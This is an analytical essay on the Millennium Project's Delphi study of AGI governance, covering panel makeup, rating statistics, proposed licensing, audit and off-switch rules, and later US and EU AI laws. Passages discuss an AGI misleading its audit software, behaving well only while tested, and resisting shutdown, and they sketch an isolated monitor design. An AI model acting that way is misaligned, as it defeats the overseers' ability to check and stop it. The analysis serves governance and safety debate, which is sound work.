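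The Millennium Project now writes on its website that 335 futurists, diplomats and AGI experts from 65 countries "assessed" 40 potential regulations. Its 2026 publication page also lists 335 people, but 41 requirements. Whether the right number is 335 or 338 matters less than the fact that it counts sign-ins. About a third of those people assessed nothing, leaving 229 who took part in any meaningful sense.

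Of those who gave their gender, 76% were male, which is only somewhat more balanced than Phase 1.

The report also gives regional shares, without the number of people behind them. They don't fit 229 or 338, but the four largest match a total of 306 almost exactly (118, 66, 57 and 53 people). If 306 is right, at least 77 of the people in these shares never answered a question. The appendix lists 214 participants with their countries, which allows a check:

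| Region | Share in the report | Listed participants |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 38.56% | 83 (39%) |
| North America | 21.56% | 41 (19%) |
| Latin America | 18.63% | 46 (21%) |
| Asia | 17.32% | 36 (17%) |
| Africa | 2.96% | 4 (2%) |
| Other | 0.97% | 4 (2%) |

This count puts Mexico and the Caribbean in Latin America, and Turkey and Azerbaijan in Asia. The regional pattern is about the same either way, but the number of countries drops from 65 to 47. Latin America is well represented for a study of AI governance. Four people are from Africa (Egypt, Libya, Kenya and Cameroon) and two are from India.

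### Who the participants were

The appendix usually gives an employer and not a profession, so any classification is rough. Of the 214 people:

- about 50 work at universities or scientific research institutes;
- about 45 work for companies or as consultants;
- about 30 belong to organisations for futures research, including the Millennium Project;
- about a dozen work or worked for governments, a parliament or international organisations;
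- about 30 have no employer listed, only a place.

The rest are mostly at think tanks, foundations and associations. The list includes two international lawyers, two science fiction authors, a former energy minister and someone from the Icelandic Parliament, but nobody identified as a diplomat.

Only four people on the list have an employer with AI in its name. This understates the panel's expertise, since Russell is listed under his university and other academics may also work on AI. But nobody listed is at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta, and only one person is at Microsoft. Fifteen people who answered are not on the list, perhaps at their own request, so a few of them could be AI developers.

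The list also shows the effects of recruiting through Nodes. Bulgaria, whose Node chair was on the AGI team, has 12 participants, almost as many as Germany, France and the UK together (14). Five participants work for LKS, a company in Spain, and four for the Finland Futures Research Centre. Three come from the Beijing Academy of Soft Technology, whose president, Zhouying Jin, chairs the China Node. Gordon had warned about cliques of this kind. Colleagues may well have read the same papers and discussed the same ideas, so their ratings probably carry less information than the same number of ratings from strangers.

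Jin was also one of four members of the AGI team who took part, with Glenn, Gordon and José Cordeiro. Another four participants listed the Millennium Project or its Mexican branch as their affiliation. At least eight participants therefore had a direct stake in the study, and some of them rated items that their own team had written.

The effect on the percentages is probably small. If 180 people rate an item and 90 of them choose 9 or 10, the top-rating share is 50%. If all eight insiders are among the 90, removing them leaves 82 out of 172, or 48%. A two-point difference can change the order of items with similar scores, but it can't make an unpopular proposal popular. Leaving the team out, or reporting its ratings separately, would still have been better.

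Four of the 55 Phase 1 experts are also on the list: Russell, Schroeder, Faggella and Gabriel Mukobi, a doctoral student at Stanford. A "Yang Yudong" in Beijing is probably Alibaba's Yudong Yang. Beridze and Goertzel aren't listed, although both had supplied ideas for the items. Sirkka Heinonen, who had co-written the Finnish commentary on Phase 1, took part.

### How many people rated each item?

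The report gives the number of people who rated each of the five models: 184, 180, 179, 190 and 187, each about 80% of the 229. For the 41 items, which take up most of the report, it gives only percentages.

The total number of answers offers a clue. The Millennium Project counted 2,109 answers, including both ratings and text. The five models account for 920 of them, which leaves 1,189 for all the items, the comments and the open question. There are at least two ways to read this number:

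1. Each rating counts as one answer. Then the 41 items had at most 29 raters each on average (1,189 divided by 41), and fewer once the comments are subtracted.
2. Each completed block counts as one answer. Then the six blocks had at most 198 respondents each on average, again before subtracting comments.

The second reading seems more likely, because it gives a number close to the 180 or so people who rated each model. If 180 people had rated all 41 items individually, they would have produced 7,380 ratings, far more than the reported total. But the report doesn't define "answer", and people could skip items within a block, so even the second reading doesn't show how many people rated any particular item.

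If one person changes a rating from 8 to 9, the share of top ratings rises by more than three percentage points with 29 raters, but by only about half a point with 180. A five-point gap between two items could therefore reflect the ratings of one or two people on the first reading, or nine on the second.

The report also gives no medians for the items, no measure of how far opinions differed, no threshold for consensus and no count of revised answers. Readers can work out a median for each model from the published counts, but not for each item. Glenn later published a book on the study with appendices on the regions and the participants, but its table of contents lists none on revisions or the distribution of the ratings. These numbers should have been easy to produce, since the software had to store everyone's current answers to show group results.

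### Was a broad panel a good idea?

The Millennium Project invited others besides AGI experts because it reasoned that trusted global governance would also need politicians, lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists. This argument is sensible for some of the questions. Whether countries would accept a UN agency with random access to AGI code is a political question, and a diplomat may well be able to answer it better than a computer scientist.

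It is less convincing for technical items. Participants judged whether developers should prove that an AGI is safe and aligned, and whether software inside it should audit it in real time. Non-specialists can want these things, but judging whether they are possible takes technical knowledge. One participant objected that "safety" was still too vague to prove. The project asked people to skip questions they weren't comfortable with, which helps only if they recognise the limits of their knowledge.

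The bigger problem is that the project only partly recruited the panel it had argued for. It had many academics, consultants and futurists, but few people who would have to negotiate a treaty, write a licensing law or build a system that complies with one. The report doesn't break the ratings down by profession, so readers can't tell whether the few lawyers and officials on the panel rated a proposal as highly as the futurists did.

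## April 2024: results on licensing, audits and enforcement

Fifteen of the 41 items are about licensing an AGI, auditing it and dealing with developers who break the rules. The Millennium Project spread them over four blocks of the questionnaire and never described the whole scheme in one place, but the items and the executive summary fit together roughly like this:

1. **Initial audit.** The developer proves that its AGI is safe and in line with agreed international principles. Auditors also check the training material, the developer's security and staff, and the safeguards against deepfakes.
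2. **National licence.** A government that accepts the results issues a licence.
3. **UN certification.** A UN AGI Agency certifies the country's licensing procedure.
4. **Continuous audit.** While the AGI is running, software inside it reports to the national authorities and the UN agency. Users keep logs, and an independent body monitors compliance.
5. **Inspections.** Authorised third parties turn up unannounced to test whether the AGI still meets the terms of its licence. The UN agency can examine its code at random.
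6. **Sanctions.** Liability laws settle who answers for damage. Governments and the UN agency can cut off the chips and electricity of serious repeat offenders.

The third step is ambiguous about what the UN agency would certify. The questions refer to certifying "national licensing procedures", so if a Canadian company built an AGI, the agency would examine Canada's licensing office and leave the individual AGI to Canada. But the item on proof of safety refers to UN certification of "a national license", which suggests that the agency would also have to approve the licence for this particular system. It would then have a case for every AGI, instead of about one for each country with AGI developers, and could block any of them.

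The items also give the government no power to fine the developer or withdraw the licence if an inspector finds that an AGI no longer meets the licence's terms. One participant addressed this by describing how regulators treat medicines. The producer tests the product and reports the results, and the licensing agency monitors its use and can revoke the licence if there are unwanted effects. Another liked the rules for aviation, which include approved parts, tests for pilots at least once a year, and spot checks.

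### The scores

| Item | Stage | Top-rating share |
|---|---|---|
| Stringent security, secure infrastructure and vetting of staff | Before the licence | 59% |
| Proof of safety before UN certification | Before the licence | 57% |
| Safeguards against deepfakes and disinformation | Before the licence | 52% |
| Proof of alignment with agreed principles | Before the licence | 50% |
| Audit of training material | Before the licence | 49% |
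| Unscheduled inspections | In operation | 47% |
| Continuous audit as part of national licensing | In operation | 44% |
| Clear liability laws | After harm | 40% |
| Random UN access to the code | In operation | 40% |
| National licensing ("trust label") | The licence itself | 39% |
| Independent monitor modelled on the UN's climate panel | In operation | 38% |
| Control of chips and electricity for repeat offenders | After violations | 38% |
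| Users' logs | In operation | 33% |
| UN governance software in every AGI | In operation | 33% |
| Real-time audit by embedded software | In operation | 29% |

The five items with the highest shares all concern checks before licensing and average 53%, while the seven on supervising an AGI in operation average 38%. The division is rough, since security has to last as long as the system does, but participants seem to have favoured checks before licensing over supervision afterwards. This is at odds with Glenn's case for continuous audits. Perhaps the panel disagreed with him, or perhaps some participants relied on the invitation's shorter definition of AGI, which leaves out self-editing.

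National licensing got 39%, less than most of the things a licence is supposed to guarantee. The words "trust label" may have put respondents off, since they sound more like a product sticker than a legal requirement.

Small differences between ratings may not mean much, because the number of people who rated each item is unknown and different people may have answered different sets of questions. In its invitation, The Millennium Project recommended the first two sets to people with AI experience and said that the third and fourth had more to do with international governance.

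Participants' comments explain some of the scores, but The Millennium Project condensed them and doesn't indicate how many people held each view.

### Proving that an AGI is safe

One participant said that proof of safety was essential but that "safety" was too vague a standard. They suggested starting with red lines, or obviously unacceptable behaviour, such as an AGI copying itself or advising terrorists on designing bioweapons. Developers would then have to supply a formal mathematical proof that their system cannot cross those lines.

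Red lines would make the auditor's job much clearer. Whether developers could prove that they comply is another matter. "Does not copy itself to another computer" is at least something one can define in technical terms. "Does not help with bioweapons" depends on the meaning of a conversation, and a question about growing bacteria could come from a student or a terrorist. For red lines like this one, auditors would probably have to rely on testing, which can show that a system fails but can't rule out that it would fail in a situation nobody tried. (The red line on copying also conflicts with another item in the questionnaire, which would allow self-replication under human supervision.)

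One participant had similar doubts about alignment and couldn't see what would count as proof, since people can't establish it even about one another. Under the item, developers would have to prove alignment with the principles of organisations such as UNESCO and the OECD, but The Millennium Project writes in the same report that work on AI principles had mostly focused on narrow AI. A developer could therefore prove alignment with all of these principles without showing how the system behaves when it acts on its own.

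The other two items with shares above 50% have little to do with AGI specifically. One participant made this point, describing security as a matter of cyber infrastructure and deepfakes as an issue for all of AI. Most people would presumably want chatbot developers to have secure servers and safeguards against disinformation too, so these scores aren't strong evidence of support for a special AGI licence.

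One participant wanted deepfakes labeled rather than prevented, because film studios use them legitimately. Another worried less about firewalls than about the people running the system, because criminals could bribe them or threaten their families. This participant wanted the operators to have secure jobs, protection for their families, and salaries high enough to make bribes unattractive.

### Auditing the training material

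The item on training material would have auditors check it before licensing "to avoid biases and inculcate shared human values". The objections were mostly practical. A participant noted that training datasets may contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and thought it nearly impossible to audit them. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need several thousand years to read one trillion tokens.

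Auditors wouldn't have to read the whole dataset, because software could search it for certain kinds of text, such as instructions for making weapons, and people could read samples. No one in the published comments considered this method. It would help with dangerous information but not much with values, because it is hard to agree on what to look for. One participant said that experts count 150 or more cognitive biases and doubted that auditors could agree on which material does damage. Another noted that values differ between cultures and groups.

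Companies would also have reasons to withhold their training data. The participant who raised the size of the datasets expected developers to guard their competitive edge, and feared that sharing the data, even confidentially, could create security holes. This person wanted inspectors to check the system's output instead, which is more manageable and examines the AGI's behavior directly. But an AGI that can tell when it is being tested could behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

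### Who would do the auditing?

One participant gave high ratings to proof of safety and alignment with international standards but only average ratings to continuous audits. This person thought the objective was good but asked, "what organization is a truly impartial judge?" Others asked who regulates the regulators, or pointed out that regulators bring their own cultural biases.

In reply to the questionnaire's open question, one participant suggested that countries not directly involved in AI carry out the audits. These countries have the advantage of having no AI companies to protect, but they also have fewer people who could audit an AGI. Many of them depend on the US or China for trade and technology, so they may be less neutral than they look. Another participant proposed an independent board of evaluators from around the world. This would make it easier to find experts, but many of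 the best candidates would probably have worked for the companies they were auditing.

The questionnaire proposed an independent system like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that would continually monitor AGIs and their compliance with licence rules. The comparison is confusing because the IPCC reviews research on climate change and does not monitor compliance. One participant wanted an IPCC-like organisation to supply information to the agency that implements the rules, which is much closer to what the IPCC does. The 38% could include people who liked this version, and people who wanted an inspector may have given a low rating because of the reference to the IPCC.

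### Software inside the AGI

Three items involve monitoring an AGI continuously. In the most popular (44%), the UN agency would certify national licensing procedures that include continuous audits, but the item doesn't specify how the audits would work. Another (29%) would connect the agency to every AGI and every national governance system through embedded software that audits in real time, presumably by sending information out of the AGI. In the third (33%), every AGI would contain UN governance software that is continually updated, like an antivirus program, presumably with new rules.

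Supporters saw embedded software as a normal safety device. One compared it to a governor, the part that keeps an engine from running too fast. Another considered continuous audits the only requirement unique to AGI.

The main objection to the UN monitoring software was that it would end up in the wrong systems, because developers who ignore laws and treaties wouldn't install it. One participant argued for this reason that it should be voluntary. Another thought real-time monitoring was possible in totalitarian countries but very difficult in democracies. Some participants also worried that the software would stifle innovation and slow down start-ups.

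The objection about bad actors applies to almost any law. Food inspections, for example, are still useful even though some restaurants avoid them. The objection is stronger here if a single unmonitored AGI could do enormous harm. Even then, embedded software could catch a law-abiding developer's system that has gone wrong by accident, which may be the more common case.

Two technical problems get little attention. The first is that an AGI that can edit its own code might also edit or mislead the software that audits it. The second is that a UN program with access to every AGI in the world would be a very attractive target for hackers. One participant did warn that attackers could exploit an off-switch, and the same risk applies to any channel that lets outsiders change how an AGI behaves.

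The 15-point gap between continuous audits in general and embedded audits may mean that a fair number of participants wanted the audits but not the software. The comments make this plausible, but the 44% item also mentions national licensing and alignment with "societal values and priorities", and some participants may have rated it highly because of those.

### Logs, inspections and access to the code

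A third of respondents gave a top rating to requiring users to keep a log of their AGI use, "like a flight recorder", so that investigators could reconstruct a decision. One supporter noted that the causes of plane crashes were much harder to find before planes had flight recorders. An AGI log could reveal intrusions and why a system went outside its limits.

Another participant called the log "an open door for privacy violations". A third asked which users would keep one and who would receive the data. Both sides have a point, but they may have had different users in mind. A hospital that uses an AGI to choose treatments can reasonably keep a log, which would help patients if something went wrong. Someone who asks an AGI about their marriage would be recording private matters for the authorities. The item doesn't distinguish between the two. Its comparison to a flight recorder also doesn't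 fit, because a flight recorder is part of the aircraft and passengers don't have to keep one.

Unscheduled inspections scored higher than random access to the code, 47% to 40%. The UN's role may be a factor, since "authorized third parties" would carry out the inspections, while the UN agency would examine the code. One participant thought UN access would be helpful but hard for some countries to accept, and suggested giving access to national agencies, which would report to the UN.

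The code access is meant "to review ethics", but it's doubtful that this would work. The behaviour of current AI systems depends mainly on billions of numbers learned in training, and the code around them reveals little about how a system will treat people. UN reviewers would learn more from running the system than from reading its code, unless AGI turns out to work very differently.

### Developers who won't cooperate

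The proposal to intercept chip deliveries and limit electricity for "serious repeat offenders" is the only real punishment among the 15 items. One participant thought the UN could never do this, because its charter doesn't provide for it and it would take a significant expansion of international policing powers. Another expected chip controls to feed black markets. A third thought nothing in the block was enforceable as long as private individuals can own computers.

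On the other side, one participant argued that governments have to limit the resources needed to build a dangerous AGI, as they do with uranium enrichment. As in Phase 1, the answer depends on how much hardware AGI will need. If it needs enormous data centres, national governments could probably impose this sanction without the UN. The word "repeat" is also a problem, because a sanction that begins after several serious violations does not protect against the first.

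One commenter proposed rewarding developers instead of punishing them, arguing that compulsory registration "just leads to clandestine systems". Developers who volunteer for monitoring should get early access to the most advanced chips and research, so that fewer systems "grow in the dark". This would have to happen soon, because better algorithms could eventually make advanced chips and data centres unnecessary and the reward worthless.

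This could work well for small companies and universities that can't get enough chips. It is less likely to attract the largest developers, who can already buy them, or a military programme that values secrecy more than hardware. It would also speed up the development of powerful AI, though only by cooperative developers, which anyone who wants to slow down AGI would see as a serious drawback. A cheaper reward, suggested in another comment, is an international mark of approval, like certification by the standards body ISO, that investors, company boards and governments would insist on. That gives even large companies a reason to take part, provided that customers and investors care about the mark.

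Several participants doubted that force would work. One wanted the UN to rely on persuasion and awareness, since it can't enforce rules in sovereign countries. Another opposed giving the agency any enforcement powers. By contrast, one participant wanted a system modelled on nuclear arms control, but with stronger sanctions and every country as a member. An intermediate proposal was an international court that could impose sanctions or seek compensation for the worst violations.

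Liability laws appealed to a participant who saw no way to enforce licences. The participant reasoned that governments that can prevent very little should at least be able to hold people responsible afterwards, but feared that legislators know too little about the technology to write good laws. Liability works best for harm that a company can pay for. It would give a developer a strong reason to avoid releasing a faulty medical AI, but it's not much use against a catastrophe, because damages could exceed everything the company owns and there might be no functioning court to award them.

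### What a top-rating share hides

Only ratings of 9 and 10 count towards these percentages. The following numbers are invented and show how 20 people might rate two items:

| Rating | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 people | 5 people |
| 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 |
| **Top-rating share** | **30%** | **40%** |
| **Average** | **7.9** | **5.5** |

Item B ranks higher, although half the group strongly dislikes it. Nobody dislikes item A, and 18 of the 20 people rate it at least 7. A government looking for a rule that most people would accept would choose A.

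In the embedded audit question, 29% of respondents chose 9 or 10. If the scale starts at 1, the average rating could be as low as 3.3 (if 29% chose 9 and everyone else chose 1) or as high as 8.6 (if 29% chose 10 and everyone else chose 8). For security, which 59% rated 9 or 10, the average must lie between 5.7 and 9.2. The two ranges overlap, so the published figures don't prove that security had the higher average, though it very probably did.

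The comments show that some ratings fell just below the cut-off. Besides the participant who gave UN governance software a 7, another gave 8s to two items in a different block, calling them sound but doubting that the UN could implement them. The two items were probably unscheduled inspections and access to the code, the last two in the published list.

More than half of the people who rated security, proof of safety and safeguards against deepfakes chose 9 or 10, so each of these items has a median of at least 9, which is strong support within this panel. For eleven items, fewer than half chose 9 or 10, so the median of each is at most 8 and could be far lower.

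### From scores to recommendations

The executive summary presents the items as recommendations for developers, governments, the UN and users. It gives percentages for the five governance models but none for the items, so someone who reads only the summary can't tell which recommendations the panel favored.

The list for developers presents embedded audit (29%) as a plain instruction to connect the AGI to national governance systems. It looks as important as the first recommendation, to prove safety, which had about twice the share (57%), and the one just above embedded audit, to keep an AGI from controlling its own power switch, which had 66%.

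The list for governments makes this worse because it recommends a licence that depends on an audit of the "elements listed above" for developers, which include embedded audit. A developer could therefore be refused a licence for lacking a feature that 71% of respondents did not give a top rating.

Other changes are smaller but still affect the meaning:

- **Liability:** participants rated a "clarification" of national liability laws. The summary tells governments to create them.
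- **UN software:** the item would put it in every AGI. The summary only asks the UN to "consider" developing it, and limits it to certified AGIs. Embedded audit had a lower score but got no such softening.
- **Repetition:** users' logs (33%) appear under both governments and users, and control of chips and electricity (38%) under both governments and the UN. Security, the highest-rated of the 15 items, appears once.
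- **Omissions:** the independent monitor (38%) is missing, even though four items with lower or equal shares are included. So is a direct recommendation that people should be able to turn off an AGI that breaks its rules, which had 70%.

The section is called a summary of recommendations, and most of its entries read like instructions, although The Millennium Project introduces the lists as "potential" regulations that should be considered and gives the percentages a few pages later. Low scores aren't a reason to leave an item out, since a proposal with many 7s and 8s may be quite acceptable. But adding the percentage after each entry, as was done for the governance models, would have solved most of the problem.

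The summary also claims that most participants recognised the threat of unregulated AGI, and that some form of global governance with national licensing and audit systems will "hence" be necessary. The published scores are not enough to confirm this. Only 39% gave national licensing a top rating. Many others may have considered it necessary and given it a 7 or 8, but the report doesn't publish those ratings.

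### Licensing and audits in law by December 2026

Some American states have since passed laws on independent AI audits, but these laws don't require developers to have a licence. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require such audits. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), from January 2028 developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, must hire an independent auditor every year if they earned more than $500 million the year before. Penalties under the law are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In September 2026 California passed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring audits. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set up a system for designating qualified auditors, who may not accept payment that depends on their findings (GovBuddy, *SB 813*,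 2026). Developers don't have to hire one of these auditors to build or operate an AI system. From 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits covered by AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An early version of SB 813 would have rewarded developers for voluntary certification. If a certified system caused harm, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The final law only makes an audit relevant evidence.

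Parts of the EU's AI Act rely on developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, whereas Illinois requires independent checks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which six large technology companies signed, includes external auditors but is voluntary. It neither sets up a common auditor nor prescribes a method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, according to a White House statement cited in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company can therefore choose its own auditor.

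## April 2024: results on rules built into the AI system

Participants rated rules for the AGI itself more highly than the institutions that would license and audit it. Seventeen of the 41 items cover what an AGI must be able to do or must never do. On average, 58% of participants gave these items the top rating, compared with 43% for the 15 items on licensing, audits and enforcement. The five items with the highest shares of top ratings in the study are all among the 17.

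| Item | Subject | Top-rating share |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot disable the human-controlled off-switch or another AGI's, or prevent human intervention | Shutdown | 75% |
| Identifies as AI, never as a person | Conduct | 74% |
| Allows no operation or changes by unauthorised people or machines | Conduct | 73% |
| Human and automatic ability to turn it off when it violates operating rules | Shutdown | 70% |
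| No subliminal or psychological techniques to manipulate people | Conduct | 68% |
| No modification of historical data or records | Conduct | 66% |
| Cannot turn its own power switch, or another AGI's, on or off | Shutdown | 66% |
| Proof of automatic shutdown if it violates rules | Shutdown | 65% |
| Specifies that its output comes from an AGI | Conduct | 60% |
| Respects Asimov's three laws of robotics | Conduct | 60% |
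| Built-in software that pauses it after an unexpected or undesired action | Shutdown | 55% |
| Criteria for when to act alone and when to check with people | Conduct | 52% |
| Supports human development instead of treating people as commodities | Conduct | 51% |
| Can tell how people act from how they should act | Conduct | 45% |
| Can explain why it requests an action | Conduct | 41% |
| Human supervision of self-improvement and self-replication | Conduct | 41% |
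| Self-reflection and compassion | Conduct | 29% |

One participant rated a block of these rules higher than the previous two blocks because the rules were clear and applied strictly to the AGI. This person thought limits inside the system were more realistic and would reassure users sooner. None of the 17 items mentions the UN, so people who distrusted the UN also had less reason to rate them low.

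### Why a high score doesn't make a rule feasible

The Millennium Project asked in its invitation for judgements on the elements "necessary" for safe and productive governance. It didn't ask whether anyone could build them, and an element can be necessary even if no one can build it yet.

The two highest-rated items have almost the same score, but one is much harder to achieve than the other. A developer can train a chatbot to identify itself as AI, and testers can check this by asking it. But nobody has shown how to guarantee that a system at least as capable as its engineers will never find a way to disable its off-switch. In some tests, existing models have acted against shutdown instructions. The 75% score shows that participants badly wanted this protection, which is a good reason to fund research on it, but a licensing authority that demanded proof of it today might have to refuse every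 application.

Low scores are just as hard to interpret. The 41% for explaining actions could mean that many people didn't care about explanations, or that they doubted an AGI could give reliable ones.

### Automatic shutdown without self-shutdown

Two of the shutdown items seem to contradict each other. One, given a top rating by 65% of respondents, requires an AGI to shut down automatically if it violates a rule. The other, given a top rating by 66%, forbids an AGI to turn its own power switch on or off. If the same people rated both items, at least 31% of them gave both a top rating, because the two shares add up to 131%.

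Whether this is a real contradiction depends on where the shutdown mechanism is. The AGI is turning itself off if the software that detects violations is part of it, but not if a separate device cuts the power.

In the executive summary, The Millennium Project avoids the problem by adding an exception: an AGI may not operate power switches "without some predetermined procedure". Participants rated the ban without this exception. The exception weakens the rule considerably. A procedure could let an AGI restart itself or turn off a rival, and the AGI might be able to edit the procedure.

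A design that satisfies both items without the exception could work like this:

1. The developer puts a monitor on separate hardware with its own power supply. The AGI sends it data but cannot change it.
2. The monitor looks for violations that it can measure, such as an attempt to copy files to an outside computer.
3. When it finds one, it cuts the AGI's access to networks and equipment, hands essential work to a backup, and then turns off the power.
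4. Staff can start the same procedure by hand. The AGI can ask them to, but they decide.
5. Only authorised people can turn the AGI on again.

The monitor would have to be ordinary software or an ANI. If it were an AGI, it would control another AGI's power switch, which the 66% item also forbids.

Even this design has a loophole, because an AGI whose goal was to shut down could deliberately break a rule. Any automatic shutdown that responds to the AGI's behaviour gives it some indirect control over whether it shuts down, which is tolerable if the backup works.

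A more serious problem is that a power switch only stops the machines it is connected to. One participant worried about an AGI that spreads like a virus, and proposed keeping AGI in a controlled environment where it cannot change its code, training data or security settings. It would get extra hardware or network access only if people approved it for a specific purpose. The AGI could suggest improvements, which developers might include in the next release.

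This would make the off-switch much more reliable. It would also stop the AGI from editing its own code, so the proposal comes close to a ban on AGI as the study defines it. The panel's view of such a ban is unknown. Someone who gave a low rating to supervised self-improvement and self-replication (41%) might have wanted to forbid both or thought supervision too restrictive. The executive summary requires human supervision for self-replication but only "guidelines" for self-improvement.

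### When turning it off does harm

Several participants warned that a sudden shutdown could be dangerous. One gave the example of health services, where an unexpected shutdown could threaten lives, and concluded that an AGI should have no kill switch for itself or others. But patients are in the same danger if a monitor or a nervous employee shuts the system down, so this is also an argument against automatic shutdown. Another participant would let an AGI turn itself off unless it manages critical infrastructure.

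One suggestion was to switch off individual modules instead of the whole AGI. Suppose a hospital's AGI schedules operations, orders drugs and adjusts ventilators, and it starts ordering the wrong doses. Staff could block its drug orders and let it keep adjusting the ventilators. This works well when the fault is confined to one function. If the same faulty reasoning controls all three, leaving the AGI in charge of the ventilators could be the worst choice, and the hospital needs doctors and equipment that can take over completely.

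The participant who suggested modules also pointed out that human error could trigger an off-switch and attackers could use it. For example, a criminal could shut down a city's water system just by switching off the AGI that runs it. The rule against unauthorised operation (73%) addresses this, but stricter authorisation makes the switch slower to use in an emergency. One compromise is to let a single operator pause the AGI's riskier functions and require two for a full shutdown.

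The item on pausing (55%) covers actions not anticipated in the AGI's utility function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is. But an AGI is supposed to find novel strategies, so some unanticipated actions are desirable. Software that followed this rule literally might pause an AGI just as it found a better treatment for a disease. Today's language models also contain no such written formula to check an action against. A list of specific forbidden actions would be a more practical trigger for a pause.

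### Auditing an AGI's inner states

The pause item also covers why an AGI failed, and the item on explanations (41%) covers why an AGI requests an action and what it assumes. One participant doubted that outsiders could ever answer such questions by looking inside a mind, natural or artificial.

The participant, who called provable AGI "a fantasy", based the argument on enactivism, the theory that thinking arises from a being's interaction with its surroundings rather than consisting of representations stored in its head. If AGI turns out to be like this, an idea inside it would have no meaning on its own for an auditor to find. Auditors could still monitor and question what the AGI does, because its thinking would involve interacting with the outside world.

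The participant claimed only that audit software makes no sense if enactivism is true of AGI, and enactivism is a contested theory. Auditors also may not need to understand a system fully. If an internal pattern nearly always appears just before a system breaks a rule, they can use it as a warning without knowing what it means. Such a warning can be useful even if it misses some cases, so the objection is much stronger against proof than against monitoring.

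An AGI's explanation of an action can sound convincing but have little to do with what caused the action. Testers can check some explanations without looking inside the system. If an AGI rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason, they can submit the same application with a higher income. If the AGI still rejects it, the explanation was at best incomplete.

### Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov, a science fiction writer, gave the robots in his stories three laws, in order of priority:

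1. A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
2. It must obey humans, unless this conflicts with preventing harm.
3. It must protect itself, unless this conflicts with preventing harm or obeying.

One participant objected that Asimov's laws are a plot device, and that Asimov repeatedly made fun of how inadequate and contradictory they are. The laws also conflict with the highest-rated item in the study (75%), which forbids an AGI to prevent human intervention. If a doctor ordered an AGI that runs ventilators to shut down, and patients would die as a result, the AGI would have to refuse, because the law against letting people come to harm overrides the duty to obey. That refusal would violate the highest-rated item. If the same people rated both items, at least 35% gave a top rating to both.

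Many of them probably just meant that an AGI shouldn't hurt people. But at least one participant took the laws more literally and argued that an AI with the power to act against offenders would violate them. The executive summary tells developers to respect the laws but doesn't mention the objection. A legal requirement to respect them would be close to useless, because a court would first have to decide what counts as harm and how much of it an AGI must prevent.

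### Judgement, compassion and records

The item on compassion and self-reflection (29%) got one of the lowest scores in the study. A supporter argued that an AGI needs compassion because, unlike a knife, which does only what its user intends, it can act on its own. One opponent replied that compassion depends on culture, that the word makes a machine sound human, and that rules should use measurable criteria. Another thought that compassion could make manipulation and deceit easier. The supporter has identified a real problem, but a regulator can test whether a system gives dangerous advice to a distressed user far more easily than whether it has compassion.

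Distinguishing how people act from how they should act (45%) is difficult for a related reason. As one participant noted, people struggle with this themselves, and an AGI would learn from data that people produced. Supporting human development (51%) is even vaguer, and the item specifies nothing an inspector could measure.

Criteria for when an AGI may act alone (52%) look more practical. One participant admired the idea but thought it almost impossible to cover every situation at scale. Regulators could start with a short list of actions that always need human approval, such as changing a patient's medication or transferring large sums. The item describes the AGI applying the criteria, while the executive summary calls for governments to establish them. The summary's version fits this approach better, because an AGI that decides for itself when to ask may decide wrongly.

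The ban on modifying historical data or records received 66%, but nobody discusses it in the published comments. The ban would stop an AGI from hiding its mistakes by rewriting its logs. Read literally, it would also stop a hospital's AGI from correcting a wrong blood type. A better rule would let the system add corrections but require it to keep the original entry.

### Disclosure and manipulation in EU law

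By December 2026 the EU's AI Act had binding rules on disclosure and manipulation. These rules also apply to today's AI, so participants didn't need to believe in AGI to want similar ones.

The Act, like the questionnaire, treats identifying as AI and labelling output separately. According to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The study's item (74%) has no such exception, so taken literally it would stop an AGI from playing Napoleon in a history lesson even if every pupil knew it was an AI.

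Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) gives the starting date as 2 August for new systems and 2 December for those already on the market. Standard editing functions are exempt. Under a voluntary code of practice, texts below 200 tokens need no watermark.

People can't see these marks. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A shop can therefore publish AI-written product descriptions without a visible label. These rules fall short of the item on labelling output (60%), which covers everything an AGI produces.

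Even complete labelling would have limits. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that a label shows how someone made a text or image but not whether it is true, and that fraudsters are least likely to use one.

The item on manipulation (68%) bans manipulative techniques whether or not they do harm. The Act, as worded in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A shopping assistant that invents a shortage to sell a cheap umbrella would break the study's rule but probably not this part of the Act. The same trick could break the Act if it pushed someone into a ruinous loan.

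The Act covers both sellers and users of a manipulative system, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The study's executive summary includes the ban only in its list for users, which is odd because the AGI may be manipulating those users.

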